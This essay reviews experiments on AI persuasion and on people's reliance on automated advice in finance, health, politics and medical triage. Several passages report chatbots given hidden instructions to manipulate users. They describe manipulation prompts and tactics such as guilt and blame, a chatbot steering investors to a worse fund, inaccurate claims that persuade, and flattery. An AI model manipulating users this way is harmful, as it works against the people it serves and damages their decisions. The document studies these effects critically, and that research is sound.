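Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. With the manipulation prompt, 713 people staked some of their bonus and 431 did not, for odds of 1.65. With the cards, 531 did and 489 did not, for odds of 1.09. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.52. Odds ratios can make a change sound larger than it is. The odds ratio for moving much further toward the promoted fund is 4.76, but the shares being compared are 49% and 17%, and the first is less than three times the second.

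The model therefore had a large effect on the imaginary money and a smaller one on the bonus, although both prompts raised staking significantly. Requests for an adviser did not change significantly, though they might have fallen if the conversations had made people feel too sure to need more help.

The paper calls the split between the funds a belief, but it is closer to a stated intention. It depends on how people expect the funds to perform as well as on how much risk they accept. Suppose a good year is equally likely for both funds, with probability q, and take the stated returns at face value. The risky fund then has the higher expected return when

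25q − 25(1 − q) > 8q − 2(1 − q), which gives q > 57.5%.

Someone who cares only about average profit, as the instructions suggested, should move everything to the risky fund if the model raises her estimate of q from 55% to 60%, even with no change in her appetite for risk.

### When staking the bonus is the safe choice

How risky it is to stake the bonus depends on the portfolio. If a participant put everything in the risky fund, a good year would earn her an extra £1 and a bad year would cost her 50 pence. The threshold formula implies she should stake the bonus if she thinks the chance of a good year is above 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one in three. If she put everything in the stable fund, a good year would still double her stake, because an 8% return is above the 5% cutoff. A bad year would cost her nothing, because a 2% loss is too small to count. On the stated returns, the same is true of any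 portfolio with less than about 13% in the risky fund.

A model that talked people into the stable fund could therefore have made them more willing to stake the bonus by making the stake safer. The published tables combine people who heard the case for the risky fund with those who heard the case for the stable one, so we can't tell from them whether this happened. If staking had risen from 52% to 72% among people who heard the case for the stable fund and stayed at 52% among the others, the combined figure for groups of equal size would be 62%, which is what the researchers found with the manipulation prompt.

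The table also counts stakes on any fund, so it includes someone who rejected the model's advice and put money on her own portfolio. The results therefore give only a partial answer to this section's question. People who talked to the model were more willing to put money on their final choice, and they more often chose the fund the model promoted, but the tables do not report stakes separately for those who chose that fund.

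People could have staked more because discussing their portfolio for at least five exchanges made them more confident. The closing survey covered financial knowledge, attitudes to AI and attitudes to financial risk, but not how sure people were of their split. If people who heard the case for the risky fund described themselves in the survey as more willing to take financial risks than those who heard the case for the stable one, that would suggest the conversation had changed more than their view of the two funds.

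### A stronger supplement or a safer one

In the health task, 3,189 people chose a topic (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and compared two invented supplements. One of the sleep tablets worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes and had few side effects. After the conversation or the cards, participants could ask to consult a health adviser. They could also spend some or all of their bonus on a trial of the supplement they preferred, with three days costing 20% of the bonus and seven days costing all of it.

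The public policy task had a similar structure, with a petition to sign and a chance to donate some of the bonus to a campaign group that the researchers had invented. The table gives the odds ratios for all three subjects, compared with the cards. The first number in each cell is for the manipulation prompt and the second for the goal-only prompt. An asterisk marks ratios whose 95% interval excludes 1.

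| | Finance | Health | Public policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved much further toward the promoted option | 4.76*, 3.53* | 1.04, 0.73* | 1.46*, 1.39* |
| Switched to the promoted option | 3.44*, 3.05* | 1.42*, 0.79 | 2.10*, 1.83* |
| Asked for an adviser or signed the petition | 1.20, 1.16 | 1.07, 1.05 | 1.34*, 1.25* |
| Staked or gave up money | 1.52*, 1.38* | 1.16, 1.02 | 1.25, 1.25 |

About 11% of people in the health task gave up money for a trial after the manipulation prompt, compared with 10% after the goal-only prompt and 10% after the cards. The interval for the manipulation prompt includes a rise of about four percentage points, so a modest effect remains possible. As in the finance task, the results count people who paid for the safer supplement together with those who paid for the stronger one.

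Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), describes the AI as least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the health and finance cards were very different. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, with titles such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", while the finance cards summarised the views of invented analysts. The health cards alone moved 58% of people much further toward the promoted option, while the finance cards did so for 17%. With the manipulation prompt, the figures were 59% for health, 56% for policy and 49% for finance. By this measure, the AI's advantage over the cards was larger in finance mostly because the finance cards were weak.

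The model does seem to have given worse advice on health than on finance, though. Participants rated its knowledge at about 3 out of 5 for health, compared with about 4 for finance, and found it more repetitive on health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safeguards on health topics kept it close to the information in its instructions.

The cards' six short points take less time to read than a conversation and contain fewer arguments, so the experiments can't separate the effect of talking to a model from the effect of what it said. The cards were also written to persuade people, so the odds ratios measure the model's effect relative to one-sided text. Its effect would probably be larger relative to no persuasion at all.

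Results also varied by country, and larger shifts in opinion didn't always go with more action. On health and policy, a smaller share of participants in India than elsewhere made large shifts toward the promoted option, yet participants in India were more likely to take the actions the researchers offered. This comparison includes the people who read cards, so it doesn't show that the model had a different effect in India.

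### Did manipulative tactics work?

The researchers used another language model to label each reply in the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative tactic. With the manipulation prompt, 30.3% of replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% with the goal-only prompt. Yet the two prompts had nearly the same effects. About 40% of people signed the petition with the manipulation prompt and 39% with the goal-only prompt, and 15% donated in both groups.

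Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy. The policy results support this, but the finance and health results are less clear. In both of those tasks, significantly more people moved further toward the promoted option with the manipulation prompt than with the goal-only prompt. In the health task, 55% of people who had leaned the other way switched with the manipulation prompt, compared with 41% with the goal-only prompt. The researchers did not count tactics in the finance and health conversations, because they had checked the labelling model only on policy. That model was also unreliable on difficult cases, agreeing with human raters 57% of the time.

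People were less likely to change their views when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed some other group or cast doubt on people and institutions around them. No tactic was significantly associated with signing or donating. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Randomly assigning individual tactics would show which ones work.

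The goal-only prompt is also a poor guide to how an ordinary assistant behaves, because it still gave the assistant a hidden goal. In conversations with simulated users, the researchers tested an assistant told simply to help the user decide. Only 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 22.3% under the goal-only prompt and 64.5% under the manipulation prompt.

### Two funds that track the same index

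The DeepMind experiment had no right choice of fund, so participants who switched were not necessarily worse off. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used a choice in which one fund was always worse. Its final sample had 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 chose a fund. The others played the role of human advisers or of a bank that might profit from the choice.

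Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, and first decided how much to put in an index fund every period. Only then did she see two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units for each purchase and took 3%. If she invests x units a period, her final payout is proportional to

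(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee).

A is better when x is below about 66.7, and B is better above that. For example, at x = 50, A gives 48 × 0.91 ≈ 43.7 and B gives 44 × 0.97 ≈ 42.7, while at x = 100, A gives about 89.2 and B about 91.2. Index returns multiply both payouts by the same amount, so the better fund for a given x stays better whatever the market does, and no risk preference could justify choosing the other.

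Some investors then talked to a GPT-5 mini chatbot instructed to promote one of the two funds. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model which fund was better, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time.

| Share choosing the better fund | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87% | 34% |
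| Chatbot from the investor's "bank" | 90% | 35% |
| Untrained human adviser | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The chatbot therefore helped or harmed investors a lot depending on one line in its instructions, usually after little conversation. Investors most often sent only one message. They were mostly unaware of having received bad advice, and rated their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5 when the neutral chatbot had promoted the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it had promoted the better one.

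Being able to choose well without advice only partly protected people from bad advice. Among people who had invested enough for B to be better, 88% picked it without advice, but only 48% did after a chatbot promoted A. Among people who had invested less, only 28% picked the better fund, A, without advice, perhaps because B's lower percentage fee attracted them. At least 74% picked A when a chatbot promoted it.

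Disclosure made no detectable difference to the chatbot's influence. Investors in the "bank" group knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, knowing this reduced its influence by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from an increase of about 7 points to a reduction of about 9. But the researchers did not tell investors which choice earned the bonus, so those who distrusted the bank could not know whether to do the opposite of what its chatbot recommended. A notice such as "we earn more if you choose A" would be a stronger test. However, Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment on sponsored products in which explicit disclosure also did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

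The University of Bayreuth's (2026) announcement that AI "proved more persuasive throughout the study than human financial advisers" is backed by strong evidence for untrained advisers but weak evidence for professionals, who advised only 200 investors. The difference between the chatbots and the professionals was not significant when both promoted the worse fund, and was significant only at the 10% level when both promoted the better one.

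These investors put real money on the chatbot's advice, but only a little. Given the index's stated odds, choosing the worse fund cost an investor at most about 9 pence on average. Some people may have followed the chatbot because working out the fees was not worth the effort.

The experiment also can't show that a chatbot makes people take more risk, because investors fixed the amount they put in the index before getting any advice, and both funds carried the same market risk. The chatbot most likely changed their beliefs about which fund was cheaper, and they acted on those beliefs.

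### Do facts do the persuading?

Neither investment experiment establishes what in the conversations persuaded people. Greubel and colleagues found that the AI mentioned fees in 91% of conversations and human advisers did so in 81%, but differences in the types of argument they used explained almost none of the AI's advantage. Larger studies of political persuasion have looked for the cause more directly.

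Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, 2025). The number of checkable claims in a model's replies accounted for roughly half of the explainable variation in how persuasive the models were (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025). The researchers assigned prompts at random (preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025), which makes it more likely that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion. However, a prompt that produces more claims may also change other things, such as the length of the replies.

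In the later study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI reply at the speed and length of elite competitive debaters. This cut its replies from 294 words to 55 and its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Under these limits, the AI shifted opinions by 4.2 percentage points less and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7.

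The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) likewise reports that the most persuasive arguments in the earlier study tended to be the least accurate.

### Getting people to act on what they already think

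As noted earlier, information seems to matter less for actions. The evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), in which 14,779 British adults talked to an AI. The AI either discussed a neutral topic or tried to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people who talked to the persuasive AI also donated about 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

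In the first experiment, prompts that told the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, while other prompts raised it by 0.07. Signing rose by 12 points with the fact prompts and 13 points with the others. The second experiment compared eight strategies, and giving facts about the issue raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

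The lack of correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour is weaker evidence than it sounds. The first experiment had only 15 versions of the AI and the second had eight, and those eight differed so little in their effects on signing that a real correlation would be hard to detect. The calculation also compares versions of the AI, not individuals, so it can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

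In an exploratory analysis, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it raised signing mainly among people who did. Supporters already held the relevant belief, so the conversation probably made them more willing to act on it, as the threshold route predicts. Some of the pattern could have a simpler explanation, because someone who moves from opposing a petition to being unsure about it has changed their mind but still has no reason to sign.

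Facts about what an action achieves might work better than facts about the issue. The AI that raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence was told to explain what each donation accomplishes. Professional canvassers, who were free to use their own methods, raised donations by 7 pence. But that experiment tested only one AI strategy, so something other than the facts may have caused the difference. When Hackenburg and colleagues used the same strategy in the second petition experiment, it raised signing less than the three best strategies did.

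## Do people follow automated advice when it is wrong and the stakes are real?

In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, trusting a chatbot's choice of fund cost many investors a little money without adding to their market risk. Relying on bad advice can make a person take more or less risk, depending on the advice.

A study that only counts how often people follow wrong advice measures reliance, and can't show whether they became more willing to take risks. Suppose software wrongly rates a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, as suspicious, and the radiologist accepts the rating. The patient has an unnecessary biopsy, which most people would call a cautious mistake. If the software wrongly rates a cancer as harmless and the radiologist accepts that, the patient goes home untreated. The radiologist trusted the software equally in both cases.

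### False alarms and missing alarms

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias. Crashes continued despite autopilots, and *Black Box Warning* attributes this partly to complacency and to poor decisions by people with imperfect automated guidance. Operators in power stations and chemical plants similarly watch a process that mostly controls itself and step in when something goes wrong.

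*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. An error of omission is missing a problem that the automated aid did not flag, as when a pilot overlooks a real fire because the warning light stayed off. In a chat, a user might make the first kind of error by taking a wrong dose that an assistant recommended, or the second by ignoring a dangerous symptom because the assistant never mentioned it.

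In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they see relying on automation and adopting its advice without checking as problems of how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. If so, we would expect people to make more of these errors when they are rushed or when checking is hard.

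The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the 25% line 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. They abandoned a right answer in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. These are descriptive figures from a small sample. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify, which fits the attention account better.

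### Planting errors

To measure automation bias, researchers usually take cases with known answers and make the aid wrong on some of them. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions for the first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
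|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got most of the misleading cases wrong. The drops are larger than the harm from the wrong suggestions, because right suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column. For example, if inexperienced readers would have rated 65% of cases correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their score by about 45 percentage points and the right ones raised it by about 15. A comparison group that received no suggestions would show how much of each drop the wrong suggestions caused.

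The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below what people achieved without AI advice. The review also says that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure is presumably an odds ratio, because the probability can't rise tenfold for anyone who was already right more than 10% of the time. For someone who would be right half the time without advice, a tenfold rise in the odds means being right about 91% of the time.

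*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes research on older breast-screening software in which incorrect prompts made people reading the scans miss cancers they had caught unaided. It also cites evidence that performance was worse at population scale, scoring 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

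Some of this reliance on wrong advice may not be specific to machines. The paper also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made people less accurate under either label. An experiment without a human adviser for comparison can't show that people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague who made the same mistake.

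Clinicians also follow wrong readings when they are treating real patients. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants, which exposed patients to side effects. These treatment decisions are hard to call bold or cautious, because anticoagulants reduce the risk of clots but increase the risk of bleeding.

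### Doctors using newer AI

Wrong answers from language models affect doctors too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. Showing doctors an explanation of the AI's output may not solve this. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

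Trials with planted errors show what happens when advice is wrong, but the total harm also depends on how often it is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI that reads lung tissue, in which the errors were the model's own rather than planted. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and 12 observations (0.2%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

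The 0.2% figure better indicates how much damage this system would do, but a comparison with the mammogram study should use only the 120 wrong predictions. Those predictions harmed pathologists' decisions in 12 cases, or one in ten. That is still much lower than the radiologists' failure rate, but the strict definition of harm leaves out some mistakes, and a model's natural errors may be easier to spot than errors chosen by researchers.

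*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in real consultations copied the chatbot's assessments, which should have made their notes differ from those of doctors without it. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is some reassurance about ordinary use, but the researchers did not plant errors, and the comparison could not detect copying where the doctor would have reached the chatbot's conclusion anyway.

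### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size is smoother. Students got about half right, which is no better than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, which was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. For the first four questions, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The instructions warned participants that the chatbot might be wrong and told them to think critically.

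In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% switched to the chatbot's answer if it had always been right before, and 61% did so even if it had always been wrong. The second experiment was the same but gave no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%. Chance explains part of these rates, because the researchers had picked a question on which each participant was close to guessing. They calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

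The third experiment was a much harder test of the chatbot's influence. For each of the 420 students, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with it, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows the share who gave up their right answer.

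| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students who had heard four wrong arguments in a row from the assistant were not significantly less willing to believe a fifth than students who had heard four right ones. At least in the second experiment, people did rate the always-wrong chatbot as mistaken more often than the always-right one. But they gave it only 4 out of 7 for how often it was wrong, and noticing its mistakes did not change what they did.

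Feedback protected students from a bad assistant but made them more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong. Among those who had seen the chatbot get four answers right, 67% then let it talk them out of something they knew, compared with 38% of those who had the same conversations without learning the answers. A long record of good advice could make an assistant's rare errors more dangerous. This may have happened with the radiologists, who initially saw a run of correct suggestions.

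Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall (42% compared with 17%). But the hint gave no reasons, so the difference could come from the arguments rather than the back-and-forth. Comparing conversations with a written paragraph that makes the same case would separate the two effects. Flattery may also have helped. The odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when a chatbot's opening message flattered the participant, although the researchers did not assign flattery at random.

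The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants with no special training. Across all conversations, 83% of people ended up agreeing with the chatbot and 65% with the human advisers. On the last question, the chatbot succeeded 90% of the time with a perfect record and 55% with a mixed one, but the record made little difference for the human advisers. They often had to argue for answers they did not believe, which made them easier for the chatbot to outperform.

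Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and falls only when people see evidence of mistakes. They point out that this evidence often comes late or never. Someone who follows bad dietary or career advice may not see the effects for years, and even then could blame something else.

### Investing on a machine's advice

Jones and colleagues do not mention paying participants for correct answers, so their participants lost nothing by believing the chatbot. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran three experiments with more than 1,250 people, using investment games with real gains and losses. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that participants first said whether they preferred advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. They then made a provisional investment, received advice from one or the other at random, and could change the amount.

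A conference poster, Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2023), describes two experiments, with 138 and 578 people, that are probably part of the same series. It uses a standard measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final amount − first amount) / (advised amount − first amount)

People gave advice an average weight of 0.43, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely), with no detectable difference between AI and human advisers. They slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale where 50 is indifference and 100 is a strong preference. People with strong preferences gave more weight to the kind of adviser they favored, but preferences "barely matter", according to the poster. Antipov reports that in one of the three experiments, people who distrusted AI were more likely to want a human adviser but were no less influenced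 by AI advice.

The formula also shows why reliance on advice doesn't measure risk-taking. Suppose someone plans to invest $100 and gives the adviser's recommendation a weight of 0.43. If the adviser recommends $200, she invests $143, which is more risk than she planned to take. If the adviser recommends $50, she invests $78.50, which is less.

Musso and Kappes found that disliking AI does little to protect people from its influence, but they did not test whether the advice was good, so their experiments don't show how often people follow it into a mistake. The clearest evidence on wrong advice with money at stake comes from the fund choice and from the film questions of Marcoccia and colleagues. People followed bad advice in both, but a mistake cost them only pennies.

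Other experiments also find that people can choose one adviser but follow another's advice more often. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three incentivised experiments with 1,176 people, who followed recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional. Yet most picked the professional when they could choose. The recommendations differed, so people may have found ChatGPT's better. A field experiment on investment advice, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), found that involving a human in an AI service helped largely by making the advice more emotionally appealing.

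In a 440-person experiment, people whose judgments conflicted with AI advice tended to be less confident in their decisions, especially if they rejected the advice (Salvador, 2026, *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*).

### When is it reasonable to follow?

It would be a mistake to treat every case of following wrong advice as a failure of judgment. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A doctor is right with probability p, a machine is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the doctor is

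p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + a(1 − p)].

When the doctor and the machine disagree, she is more likely than not to be right only if her accuracy, p, is greater than the machine's, a. If she is right 80% of the time and the machine 95%, her chance of being right when they disagree is 0.04/0.23, or about 17%. She should switch to the machine's answer, even though she will sometimes abandon a correct one. A study limited to the cases where she did so would count her as showing automation bias, although she was following the best available rule.

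That helps explain the results of Jones and colleagues. On the fifth question in their second experiment, students rated their confidence at 23 on a scale that the researchers treat as running from 0 (a coin toss) to 100 (certainty). The students therefore thought they were about 62% likely to be right, and it made sense to defer to any adviser they expected to do better. In the third experiment, an average confidence of 95 implies a probability of 97.5%, so the assistant's reputation alone should rarely have moved them. But people in these experiments were generally far too confident, and a student who knew that about herself could reasonably have doubted even an answer she felt sure of.

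The formula uses average accuracy, but a good decision-maker also looks at the case in front of her. If the radiologist sees an obvious tumour on the mammogram, that should count for more than the software's record. High stakes also strengthen the case for checking. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time and a second look catches half of its errors, checking prevents one error per 100 cases. That is probably worthwhile for a possible cancer, but not for a restaurant recommendation.

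*Trusting the Tool* describes appropriate reliance as trust that matches how reliable the aid is. Human-factors researchers call relying too much misuse and relying too little disuse, which they often trace to false alarms. Doctors may be underusing language models. In a trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, GPT-4 did well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In another trial, from 2026, doctors did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but not clearly better than the AI alone. They may have rejected good advice, but they could also have failed to ask the right questions.

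To measure appropriate reliance, a study has to include both right and wrong advice and record people's answers before they see it. Researchers can then calculate how often people who started out wrong accept good advice, and how often people who started out right resist bad advice. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad could score 100% on the first measure by always following advice, or 100% on the second by never following it, but would score 0% on the other.

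On the last question in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people switched 78% of the time when the chatbot argued for the truth and 63% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%. In the signal detection terms from the third section, people's sensitivity to whether the advice was right was about 0.44 with the chatbot and 0.83 with humans. People therefore seem to have been more willing to follow the chatbot's advice and worse at telling whether it was right. However, the difference between chatbot and human advisers in how much truth mattered was not statistically significant, so it needs a larger test.

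Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, a user can check a claim about bank fees in a minute if the assistant links to the bank's fee table, but a fluent argument for a diagnosis is much harder to check.

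## Do conversations get people to seek medical care when they should?

Doctors can often agree on which symptoms need attention, whereas nobody can say exactly how much risk an investor should take. Care-seeking is therefore the clearest test of whether a conversation can shift people in a helpful direction. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

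For a conversation to help, the assistant's advice has to be right, and the user has to understand it and act on it. Most published tests measure only whether the advice is right. Suppose 100 people have symptoms that need a doctor. An assistant gives 90 of them the right advice, 60 of those 90 understand it, and 30 of those 60 see a doctor. If all 100 got the right advice and the other two rates stayed the same, only about three more people would go, compared with 30 more if everyone who understood the advice acted on it.

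### The cost of each error

People can stay home when they need medical care, which can delay treatment for something serious. They can also seek care they don't need, which takes up their time, causes worry and affects other people. Hua, Na and Ayubcha cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delayed care and adverse outcomes. They also note that hospital staff start to ignore alarms when too many are false. Users might similarly come to ignore an assistant that tells everyone to go to hospital.

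The woman with the cough counted only her own gains and losses, which gave her a threshold of 5%. Suppose her visit also makes other patients wait longer, a loss of 1 unit whether or not she is ill. A visit that catches something serious then has a net gain of 18 units instead of 19, and a needless visit has a net loss of 2 instead of 1. The threshold rises to 2/20, or 10%. An assistant that considers only the user should therefore send more people to the doctor than one that also considers other patients.

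### Why good answers may not help

In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public were asked to identify the condition in medical scenarios and decide where to seek care, with or without a language model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models date from 2024. People can also choose the right care after misidentifying the condition, since someone who mistakes a heart attack for a blood clot in the lung will still call an ambulance.

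Researchers testing a model alone give it the whole case, but a user has to decide which details to type and may leave out the one that matters. Hua and colleagues wrote four cases to show how this happens. In one, the user first blames vomiting on food poisoning and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, which could mean a life-threatening emergency. In July 2026 the researchers sent the messages from these cases to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the user had answered any questions, and no first reply about the vomiting asked about chronic illness or regular medication.

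A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the nine to zero. Even then, only one of the three models asked about illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case. The instruction was more reliable at getting models to ask questions first than at getting them to ask about the missing fact. Each model received each case once per condition, so the results show that the failure happens but not how often.

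Users can also miss the advice in a long reply. Hua, Na and Ayubcha asked ChatGPT what to do about feeling dizzy. The reply began with home care, then gave a long list of reasons to call 911, and ended with the questions that would have shown which of these applied.

In a March 2024 experiment, reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues gave 600 people in Germany a real patient's written description of symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's visit and treatment at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a dedicated symptom checker, and chose again. The advice was based on the full description, so participants did not have to type in the symptoms themselves. A correct final choice earned them 6 euro cents. The table shows the share who chose correctly.

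| Right level of care | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 68.2% | 90.9% | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| See a doctor | 83.8% | 85.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| Treat at home | 16.3% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| All cases | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 64.5% |

The percentages imply that 123 people in the ChatGPT group had a case they could treat at home. The number of them who would have sought care anyway rose from 103 to 113. Five more people recognised an emergency, but only 22 people in the group had an emergency case, and the rise was not statistically significant. Overall, 39 people chose more urgent care after reading ChatGPT's advice and 11 chose less urgent care.

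This looks like people acting more readily without judging better. Ada's users did judge better, recognising many more of the home-care cases without missing more of the others. Kopka and colleagues don't report which wrong options people picked, so readers can't calculate sensitivity and criterion exactly.

Interviews with 24 other people suggest one reason advice raises urgency. Some said a list of very different possible illnesses confused them, so they would rather see a doctor quickly than work out which applied. One had been fairly sure the symptoms weren't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first.

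Before getting any advice, about 85% of people given a written case that called for home care wanted professional care. That is hard to reconcile with the patients in the first section who stayed home to avoid wasting a doctor's time. Recommending a visit for symptoms on a screen requires no time off work and causes no embarrassment, so experiments with written cases probably understate how often people stay home when they should see a doctor.

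### How good is the advice now?

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviews 19 studies. Language models chose the right level of care 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, a modest advantage over laypeople, who did so 47.3% to 62.4% of the time. Symptom checkers' accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 cases, each in 16 versions. It recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of emergencies and too much care for 64.8% of the cases that people could manage at home. Mount Sinai, whose researchers took part, reports that the tool handled textbook emergencies correctly.

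The 52% figure is less reliable than it sounds. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it comes from only four cases, two describing an asthma attack and two describing a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health fell short in 33 of the 64 responses, including 28 of the 32 about asthma but only 5 of the 32 about diabetes. A physician who reviewed some of the answers doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

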